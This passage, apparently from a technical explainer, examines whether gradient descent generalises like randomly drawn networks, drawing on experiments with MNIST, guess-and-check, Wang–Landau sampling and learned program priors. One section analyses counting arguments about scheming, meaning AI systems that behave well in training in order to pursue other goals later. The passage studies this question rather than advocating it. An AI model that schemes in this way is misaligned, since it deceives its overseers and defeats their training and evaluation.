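Engineers train networks by gradient descent rather than by drawing random weights until some fit the data. Gradient descent starts from random weights, calculates how the loss would change with each weight, and repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), uses a small batch of training examples for each step. The guarantees for random interpolators carry over to trained networks only if training arrives at each function about as often as random draws that fit the data do. A weaker claim, the volume hypothesis, is that most weight settings that fit the data also generalise well, so almost any way of finding one would work.

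A model with two weights, a and b, shows when training and random drawing agree. Its output is ax₁ + bx₂, and its only training example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and the label 5. The weights fit this example if a + 2b = 5, which is a straight line on a graph of a against b. Gradient descent moves at right angles to this line, so it ends at the point on the line nearest to where it started. If the starting weights come from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the end points have exactly the same distribution as weights drawn from that Gaussian and kept only if they fit. But if training starts from much smaller weights, every run ends close to a = 1, b = 2, the smallest weights that fit, while the random draws kept from the wider distribution are still spread along the line. Training then does better than a random draw if the true weights are near that point.

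In a network with hidden layers, the effect of each weight depends on the others, so this calculation no longer works. Finding out whether the agreement still holds requires experiments.

### Comparing function by function

In 2018, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis counted how often each function appeared among random seven-input networks and found that a function's frequency fell exponentially with its complexity. They estimated complexity by how much a compression method could shorten the function's table of 128 outputs. They proposed that this bias towards simple functions explains generalisation, but random networks alone can't show what training does.

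*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* tested the proposal directly. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell even from odd digits in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They ran the training a million times with different starting weights. Each run used 10,000 training images and stopped once the network labelled all of them correctly. The network then labelled 100 new images, and two runs counted as reaching the same function if all 100 labels matched.

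Drawing random networks until one matches all 10,000 labels isn't feasible, so the researchers used the fact that the outputs of an infinitely wide random network have a Gaussian distribution. This gives a formula for the distribution of the network's outputs on new images, given the training labels, and they took a million samples from that distribution.

There are 2^100, or about 10^30, ways to label the 100 new images. Only 913 appeared in both samples, but these made up 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random draws. For the most common labellings, the two frequencies typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the random draws. The researchers found similar agreement for several other optimisers, for images of clothing and for film reviews.

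The chance of a mistake varied a lot from image to image, and mistakes on different images were nearly independent, so a function's probability was roughly the product of 100 separate chances, one per image. The two methods therefore agreed mainly about which images are hard, and other accurate classifiers might agree about that too. However, similar accuracy is not enough to produce the overlap. The researchers also tried a standard approximation to gradient descent in infinitely wide networks. Its average error was 1.69%, but only 66% of the SGD runs produced a function that it also found.

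### Guess and check on a few images

The comparison still relied on a formula for infinite width. Chiang and colleagues (2023) avoided this by drawing finite networks at random until one fitted the training data. This is practical only for tiny training sets, because a random function matches 16 yes-or-no labels about once in 65,000 draws and 32 labels about once in four billion. They reported that random and trained networks generalised about equally well when they had the same loss, adjusted for the size of the weights. They concluded that SGD's own bias has only a secondary effect.

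Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to the starting weights. They fitted 2,000 copies of LeNet, a small image network, to 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When they drew each starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, the trained networks classified 83.6% of new images correctly and the random ones 82.8%. With better-scaled starting weights, the trained networks reached 96.3%, while the random networks' accuracy did not change.

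The scale of the weights doesn't affect how the random networks classify images, because they use ReLUs and have no biases. Doubling all the weights in a layer doubles the outputs without changing which output is larger. The scale does affect training, because large weights give large outputs, so as soon as every label is right the loss is almost zero and the steps become tiny. The network stops changing soon after it first fits the data, with some training images still close to the boundary between the two classes.

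Peleg and Hein also took networks found by guess and check, which already fitted all 16 images, and trained them further with SGD. Almost all of them improved. SGD therefore moves towards weights that are unusual among those that fit, which contradicts the volume hypothesis for training sets of this size.

Peleg and Hein then varied the width. Trained networks became more accurate as they got wider, but the accuracy of random networks stayed about the same. The chance that a random network fits the training images also stayed about the same. This directly measures a plateau like the one in the padding argument, though for fitting up to 32 labels rather than computing one particular function. Chiang and colleagues had reported that width helps random networks too, but they had compared only networks with similar adjusted losses. When Peleg and Hein adjusted the loss differently, the trend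 reversed.

Depth had the opposite effect to width. Extra layers made it harder for random networks to fit the data and lowered their accuracy, while trained networks got worse or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the network's architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well with more data.

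### A case where width defeats random drawing

A plateau in the distribution of functions doesn't help if the distribution doesn't favour the right kind of function. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) proves that this happens in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network. The task is to reconstruct a table of numbers from weighted sums of its entries. In the paper's experiments, the learner had to reconstruct a five-by-five table from 15 sums. The true table had rank one, meaning every row is a multiple of the same row, so nine numbers are enough to describe it.

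The learner writes the table as a product of two weight matrices, whose shared dimension is the width k. Each entry is a sum of k random terms, so as k grows, the entries behave more like independent Gaussian numbers. The 15 sums leave ten directions in the space of tables undetermined, and if the entries are independent, the sums give no information about those directions. Guess and check then does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. For Gaussian weights, its advantage over such a draw shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. According to an earlier theorem that Alexander and colleagues cite, gradient descent from very small weights recovers the table at any width if the sums are suitably chosen.

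Adding layers has the opposite effect in this model. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so with more layers, random draws more often produce tables of the right kind. For a rank-one table and weights rescaled to keep the product at a fixed size, the chance that a random draw fits but generalises badly falls as 1/d, where d is the number of layers. The theorem about depth covers only linear networks. The theorem about width also covers some nonlinear networks, but it holds the permitted training error fixed as the width grows, so it doesn't rule out better generalisation when the permitted error is smaller.

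Depth helped random draws here but harmed them in Peleg and Hein's image experiments, so its effect on the prior evidently depends on the task and on how one scales the weights.

### More training data

In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about random networks. They studied four tasks, using networks of up to a million weights and much more data than guess and check can handle. They used a sampling method from physics to estimate how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and accuracy on new data. Typical networks with a low training loss generally did at least as well on new data as those SGD found. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it disappeared when the network was wide enough.

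In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They used images from ten classes and networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1. If randomly drawn networks guessed evenly among the classes, one in 10^600 would fit all 600 training images, so the researchers also needed an indirect method.

Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, takes a random walk through the possible networks, flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. If a flip leads to a combination with a higher estimated count, the algorithm accepts it only with probability

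(estimated count for the old combination) / (estimated count for the new one).

The sampler always accepts a flip to a rarer combination. After each step it raises the estimate for its current combination, which makes further visits less likely. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true counts. The longest run took nearly four weeks.

The table gives the share of new images that the smallest of the three networks labelled correctly. The figure for random networks is the most common accuracy among those that fit all the training images.

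| Images | Training images | Random networks | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Full-batch gradient descent uses all the training images at every step. With more data, its accuracy lead over random networks shrinks from 30 percentage points to 13.5 for digits and from 27 to 9 for clothing. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. Comparing errors makes the result less clear. With 30 images of digits, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many. For clothing,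 the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The percentage-point gap must shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy, so it overstates how fast they are converging.

Doubling the number of weights by widening the network did not reduce accuracy. With 600 images, the accuracy of random networks rose from 75.0% to 77.1% for digits and from 67.3% to 68.1% for clothing.

Training can also do worse than a random draw. The network that learned to add modulo 113 generalised long after it had memorised its training data, a delay called grokking. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares this to cooling a liquid so fast that it turns to glass before it can crystallise. Gradient descent gets stuck at weights that fit the data without generalising, although networks that generalise occupy more of the weight space. The paper's optimiser, based on Wang–Landau sampling, removed the delay.

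The evidence is less direct for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) extends the teacher-student guarantee to transformers with several layers, using guess and check as a model of how SGD favours functions with a large volume of weights. It reports that experiments show the advantage this model predicts when a small transformer can compute the target. This supports the random-draw account but does not show that training and random drawing reach the same functions. All the networks in the direct comparisons are far smaller than current language models.

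### Which choices create the preference?

If the prior largely determines what training finds, changing the prior should change how well trained networks generalise. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) changed the prior by varying the initial weight scale in a network with seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 neurons. The neurons used tanh, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1. With tanh, larger weights make random networks produce more complicated functions.

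Mingard and colleagues drew 10^8 networks from Gaussian distributions with standard deviations from 1 to 8, before the usual adjustment for layer width. At a standard deviation of 1, simple and complex functions had about equal total probability, because the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K and the probability of each one fell at about the same rate. At 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that most random networks computed one of them.

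A small change in the rate upsets the balance. If each function's probability falls as 2^(−0.9K) instead of 2^(−K), functions of 100 bits are together about a thousand (2^10) times as likely as the simplest ones.

They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs. When the target was simple, the networks with large starting weights made far more errors on the other 64. When the target was very complex, both kinds did badly. But starting weights also affect training, as Peleg and Hein had shown, so this difference alone doesn't prove that the prior is responsible. Stronger evidence comes from a prediction made without any training. For each level of complexity, Mingard and colleagues multiplied its total probability among random networks by the chance of fitting the data, (1 − ε)^m, taking the error ε from the functions at that level closest to the target. The result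 closely matched the complexities of the functions that SGD found.

With ReLU instead of tanh, the scale of the weights hardly changed the prior's preference for simple functions. Whether a badly chosen scale weakens this preference therefore depends on the activation function.

Changing the architecture in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* also changed both the prior and the trained networks. The researchers added max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image, to a network that sorted images of clothing into two groups. With the same optimiser, the average error fell from 2.25% to 1.96%, and the most accurate function they had found became more likely under both training and random drawing.

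Weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero during training, seems to matter less. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that an image network trained on CIFAR-10 reached 86.0% accuracy on new images with the penalty and 85.8% without it. The same kind of network could also fit random labels, so neither the layout nor the training method prevents memorisation. Even without a penalty, gradient descent may favour small weights, as in the two-weight example. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats the move from "small weights" to "simple function" as a separate step in the argument. That step needs care, because the optimiser in the grokking experiments found networks with large weights that generalised.

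Full-batch gradient descent uses all the examples at every step, which removes both the order of the data and the random variation between batches. Comparing it with SGD can therefore test only their combined effect. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, full-batch training usually did slightly better than SGD. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) found that SGD did better for three networks trained on 10,000 digits, but the difference was small compared with the gap between a good network and a random guess. Neither result suggests that networks generalise because of the order in which they see the examples.

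Mingard and colleagues propose that the prior explains why large networks generalise at all, and that the optimiser may help explain why some generalise better than others. They expect that SGD helps networks learn useful features of the data, and that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from biases that training adds to those in the prior.

### Counting arguments about scheming

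People also disagree about what to count when they argue about the motives of future AI systems. A schemer is an AI that behaves well during training in order to pursue a different goal later. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of a counting argument: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to scheming, the argument is that training is more likely to produce a schemer, because a schemer could have almost any goal, while a system that isn't scheming must have a benign one.

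In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope objected that parallel reasoning would predict that neural networks always overfit, because nearly all functions that fit the training data are wrong on new data. In the MNIST experiment, trained networks made about two errors on average on the 100 new images, although only about one in 10^25 of the possible labellings has three errors or fewer. Counting functions gives the wrong prediction because some functions correspond to more weight settings than others.

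Some critics of the essay accepted that treating all goals as equally likely is a poor model of training. They defended a looser version of the argument, that many goals would lead to good behaviour in training, so one needs some reason to expect the intended one. Another reply was that engineers avoid overfitting because they spent years finding methods that prevent it, and nobody has yet done the same for scheming. The experiments above partly support this reply. Tanh networks with large starting weights overfit, and engineers had to learn not to use them, but ordinary ReLU networks favour simple functions without any special precautions.

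Counting programs instead of functions or goals makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose a schemer's program needs S bits for the scheming itself, followed by a prefix-free code for its goal. The probabilities of all such codes add up to at most one, so all schemers together have a probability of at most about 2^-S. The huge number of possible goals can therefore make up for the low probability of each one, but no more than that. If the intended goal takes G bits to specify, a system with that goal has a probability of about 2^-G. Schemers can be more likely only if S is smaller than G, and the number of possible goals doesn't determine either value. G could be large if the intended goal is complicated, or small if the network already has to represent that goal to do its work and the program only has to refer to it.

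A schemer that behaves perfectly in training fits every example, so more data of the same kind wouldn't settle whether training produces one. That would depend on the prior and whatever preferences training adds. Langosco and colleagues studied a harmless case in which the training data fit more than one goal. They trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right. It had learned a wrong but simple goal, rather than one of the countless arbitrary goals that would also have fitted the training levels.

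## What do the tiny probabilities rule out in practice?

All these arguments compare one share with another, but the shares can be extremely small. If the shortest program for a function has 1,000 bits, the function turns up about once in 2^1000 draws, or about 10^301. A computer performing 10^18 operations a second, roughly the speed of a leading supercomputer, could make about 2^85 draws in a year if each took a single operation. If it had been running since the Big Bang, it would have made about 2^118 draws, and a million such computers would have made about 2^138.

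The argument about generalisation still holds because it depends only on ratios. Suppose programs for the true function make up 2^-1000 of all programs and bad interpolators make up 2^-1100. A random program that fits the data then has about a 2^-100 chance of being bad. Shares of 2^-10 and 2^-110 would give the same result, but the search would take about a thousand draws instead of 10^301.

Greater complexity also increases computing time much more than it increases the data required. The number of examples in the guarantee for random interpolators grows with ln(1/p), where p is the true function's share, but the number of draws grows with 1/p. Going from a 1,000-bit function to a 2,000-bit one doubles the number of examples and squares the number of draws.

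A search can end sooner if it accepts any program that fits the examples, but then it usually finds a lookup table instead of the rule. With the earlier lookup tables, which start with a 50-bit instruction, a year's 2^85 draws would be enough to fit about 35 examples. Random draws would produce the 1,000-bit rule more often than a fitting table only after 950 examples. Sampling is therefore feasible only when there are too few examples to single out the rule. The guess-and-check experiments on small networks used at most 32 images.

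### Estimating a probability without sampling

For a neural network, one can start from weights that training has found and measure the region around them. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) defines this region as the nearby networks whose predictions differ from the trained network's by less than 0.01 nats on average. Nats are units of a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

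They pick a random direction in weight space and use binary search to find the distance r at which the difference reaches the limit. With n weights, the region's volume is proportional to the average of r^n over all directions. They also weight each point by the Gaussian distribution used to initialise the weights for training, which turns the volume into a probability. This keeps the answer finite even if some weights have no effect, such as those attached to a pixel that is always blank.

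For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, the estimate is one in 10^360,000,000. That is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight.

This figure is probably much too low. With 30 million weights, a direction in which the region extends 0.1% further contributes about 10^13,000 times as much to the average. A few rare directions can therefore account for nearly all the volume, and a thousand random ones will almost certainly miss them. The figure is very unlikely to be much too high, since the chance of overestimating by a factor of 10^100 is at most 10^-100. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the underestimate by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. They find these directions using records that Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, already keeps. They don't know how far the improved estimates still are from the true value.

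Computers usually store a weight in 16 or 32 bits, so 39 bits per weight is surprisingly high. Either the estimated probability is far too low, or training has moved the weights to values that the starting distribution rarely produces, or both.

The estimate also covers only one region, and other regions may contain networks that compute the same function. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer produces some of them, but a layer of 1,000 neurons has only about 10^2,568 orderings, which barely changes a probability with 360 million zeros. Networks that make the same predictions in a different way could add more to the probability, but nobody knows how much.

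Comparisons between networks are more useful than the absolute figures. Scherlis and Belrose trained two copies of an image network, one with an added penalty for correct answers on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training images, but the penalised network did worse on new ones. Its estimated region of weight space was also smaller, even when they measured it only on the ordinary training images. This agrees with the claim that networks that generalise badly occupy less of weight space, provided the errors in the two estimates are similar.

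### Simple outputs that are rare or slow

Another way to estimate a probability is to estimate the output's complexity and apply the coding theorem. Kamaludin Dingle and colleagues studied this for ordinary computable maps from inputs to outputs, which are usually much less powerful than a universal machine. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) gives their rule as

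P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b),

where K̃(x) is an estimate of the complexity of x, and a and b depend on the map. A random input is likely to give an output whose probability is close to this limit. But many simple outputs are far rarer than the limit allows.

A map's random outputs can have probabilities close to the limit of 2^-K while some simple outputs fall far below it. A machine that copies its 20 input bits to its output gives every string probability 2^-20. Most 20-bit strings have a complexity of about 20 bits, so a random output is close to the limit. The string of twenty 0s is much simpler but has the same probability. So a high probability is good evidence that an output is simple, but the converse inference is weaker. Parity also has a short description but is very rare among and/or formulas. On a universal machine, an output's probability can fall below 2^-K by at most the machine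 constant.

A function with a short program can also be impractical to compute because the program takes too long to run. For example, the earlier program that matched 14,000 labels, some of them wrong, has to build a collection of more than 2^6,566 patterns.

Leonid Levin's search method, published in 1973, takes running time into account. *Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces it with two algorithms that might solve a problem. If we run both at half speed, we finish in at most twice the time of the faster one. Levin's search does this with all programs at once, giving each program p a fraction 2^-|p| of the computing time. If p solves the problem in t steps, the search takes about 2^|p| × t steps. In bits, the cost is

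|p| + log₂ t,

so doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program. A 20-bit program that runs for a billion steps costs about 50 bits, and a 30-bit program that runs for a thousand costs about 40, so the search finds the longer program first. The pattern-matching program is about 7,600 bits long, so with its running time it would cost over 14,000 bits, no less than a plain list of the labels.

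This method keeps endless loops and slow programs from stalling the search, but it adds no information about where the solution is. A 1,000-bit program still takes at least 2^1000 steps to find. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* points out that the search also needs a fast way to check each answer.

In 1997 Jürgen Schmidhuber used a random version of this search to look for simple neural networks. It draws programs that write a network's weights, instead of drawing the weights themselves. For example, a network with 100 inputs can count how many are on if all its weights are 1. If each weight has 16 possible values, drawing all 100 correctly has a probability of 2^-400, but a short loop can write the same value 100 times. According to *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, searches of this kind beat traditional methods on toy problems. Their advantage comes from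 describing the weights with programs, which makes regular patterns of weights much more likely.

### Using partial success

A search can avoid needing exponentially many attempts if it uses information from the failed ones. If a lock has 1,000 two-way switches and opens only when all of them are right, finding the combination takes about 2^999 attempts on average. If the lock also displays the number of correct switches, we can flip them one at a time and keep each change that raises the number, which takes about a thousand attempts.

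Evolutionary search relies on this kind of feedback. Stimpson (2018), in *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming*, evolved programs that sort lists and scored them by how close each list came to being in order. Each generation had 20 programs, and the best four produced the next. Stimpson also measured the share of random programs that worked. The table uses these measurements to compare the median number of programs that random search and evolution would each test.

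| Instructions available | Variables | Share that work | Random search | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops, compare-and-swap | 2 | 1 in 760 | 530 | 4,800 |
| Loops, compare-and-swap | 20 | 1 in 474,000 | 330,000 | 210,000 |
| Jumps, compare-and-swap | 2 | 1 in 386,000 | 270,000 | 600,000 |
| Jumps, separate compare and swap | 2 | 1 in 31 million | 21 million | 700,000 |

Random search is faster on the easiest problem, but evolution is about 30 times as fast on the hardest. In the third row, the feedback may have been misleading. Stimpson suggests that evolution may have replaced part of a nearly finished loop with a single compare-and-swap, since that alone improves the order a little.

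Stimpson found that the number of generations evolution needed grew roughly as 1/√D, where D is the share of programs that work. Even if this held for a share of 2^-1000, evolution would need about 2^500 generations.

A larger share of working programs doesn't always make evolution faster, either. With two variables and the first set of instructions, that share rose from 1 in 1,750 at three statements to 1 in 270 at twenty, but the median number of generations first fell from 332 to 240, then rose to 368. On the food-collecting ant task, Langdon and Poli (1998) found that genetic programming, simulated annealing and hill climbing did not do much better than random search.

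Gradient descent gets much more information from each attempt, because calculating the effect of every weight takes only a few times as much work as calculating the loss. Training can therefore reach a region as improbable as Pythia's in a practical number of steps. Gradient descent fails when small changes to the weights give no useful feedback, as with the pseudorandom functions and large parities discussed earlier.

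To separate the effect of volume from that of the optimiser, Scherlis and Belrose write the odds that training ends in region A rather than region B as

(volume of A / volume of B) × (density of end points in A / density in B).

If region A has 10^1,000,000 times the volume of region B, the optimiser would need an equally extreme bias towards B to cancel the difference. Such a bias is possible, since training overcomes much larger ratios when it moves from a poor fit to a good one. But the volume estimates alone don't show whether training has such a strong bias among regions that fit equally well.

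### A learned prior

One can also draw programs from a different distribution. Suppose a program has 100 instructions, each from a list of 1,024. A uniform draw produces it with probability 2^-1000. Now suppose a language model trained on other programs generates the instructions one at a time, and the right next instruction has the same probability at every step.

| Probability of the right next instruction | Bits for the whole program | Average number of draws |
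|---|---|---|
| 1/1,024 | 1,000 | 10^301 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 10^30 |
| 0.8 | 32 | 4.9 billion |
| 0.9 | 15 | 38,000 |
| 0.95 | 7.4 | 170 |

If the model gives the right instruction a 90% chance at each step, a laptop can run the search, even if the model can't produce the right program on the first try. But the probabilities still add up to at most one, so making some programs more likely makes others less likely. A learned prior can therefore do worse than a uniform draw on an unfamiliar task.

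Reusing code has a similar effect. If a 200-bit subroutine gets a 10-bit name, any program that needs it once becomes 2^190 times as likely. According to *Algorithmic Information Theory*, reusing subroutines from easier problems was one of the methods Schmidhuber used to make Levin's search practical.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, measured a small learned prior for a language with seven instructions. When they drew the instructions uniformly, only 0.02% of programs had outputs they counted as interesting. They then fitted a simple model to those programs, in which the probability of each instruction depends on the two before it. The model almost never generated pairs that cancel out, such as adding one and then subtracting one, and it produced the output instruction about twice as often as before. With this model, 2.5% of programs were interesting,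 a 137-fold improvement, or about seven bits.

They also proved, under conditions much like Sterkenburg's, that a change of this kind keeps the prior universal.

### Training on random programs

Even with a good prior, a learner must search for a program again for every new task. Another approach is to train a network in advance to predict the outputs of many random programs. Given enough capacity and data, the network with the lowest average loss makes the same predictions as a weighted average over all the programs, so it would approximate Solomonoff's method without a new search for each task.

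Grau-Moya and colleagues tried this with programs that ran for at most 1,000 steps and printed up to 256 symbols. Each network trained for 500,000 training steps on batches of 128 sequences, which is 64 million (about 2^26) sequences in total. A program with a probability of 2^-50 therefore almost certainly never appeared, and a network could predict its output only from patterns shared with the output of more common programs.

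Larger networks predicted better, and all of them had a lower loss than a rough upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff's method. Predictions were worse for the outputs of longer programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested the networks on 15 tasks they had not trained on, such as reversing strings and adding binary numbers. The transformers were slightly more accurate than chance, but they quickly got worse on sequences longer than those in training. These results show some transfer, but not that the networks had learned universal prediction.

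Li and Teng conclude from their result on rare sources that important tasks which are rare in the data should appear more often in training, if necessary through synthetic examples.

In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) used random neural networks instead of random programs. Each was an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. Bloem passed random characters through one LSTM, then fed some of the output into others, so that the data gradually gained structure. Bloem then trained a transformer on about 20 million of these sequences and tested how well it predicted real text and code, which it had not been trained on.

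Bloem compared the transformer with a Markov model, which predicts each character from at most the five before it, using statistics from the same passage. The transformer did substantially better on the real text and code, and larger transformers did better still. But the Markov model did better on most of the artificial test sets. The transformer didn't solve a task in which every six random bits were followed by the same bits in reverse.

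Bloem then trained the transformer further on Wikipedia text or Linux source code. It reached about the same final accuracy as a network trained from scratch, but needed about a million fewer sequences. Training on the 20 million artificial sequences therefore saves effort only if many later tasks can use the same pretrained network.

The choice of random source makes a large difference. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) takes its training data from grids of cells that a small neural network repeatedly updates, keeping only the grids with a suitable level of complexity. Starting a language model on this data made its later training on text faster and more accurate, and worked better than starting it on ordinary web text. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite the programs that generate the training data, and scores each program by how well a network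 trained on its output performs.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained two transformers together. The generator writes programs for a small universal machine, and the learner predicts their outputs. Both start with random weights, and the generator's initial distribution is close to a fixed prior like Solomonoff's.

The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for outputs that were hard to predict, but a program can earn that reward by printing random bytes, from which there is nothing to learn. They instead rewarded outputs that would push the learner's weights in the direction the weights had moved over the most recent half of training. Outputs that the learner already predicts well barely push the weights, and random bytes push them in unrelated directions.

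The learner's predictions of text, images, speech and melodies improved steadily as computing power increased, although neither network had trained on such data. Natural data still had a small influence, because Cowsik and colleagues used web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. When they replaced the generator with the fixed prior and kept the same programming language, the predictions improved much more slowly.
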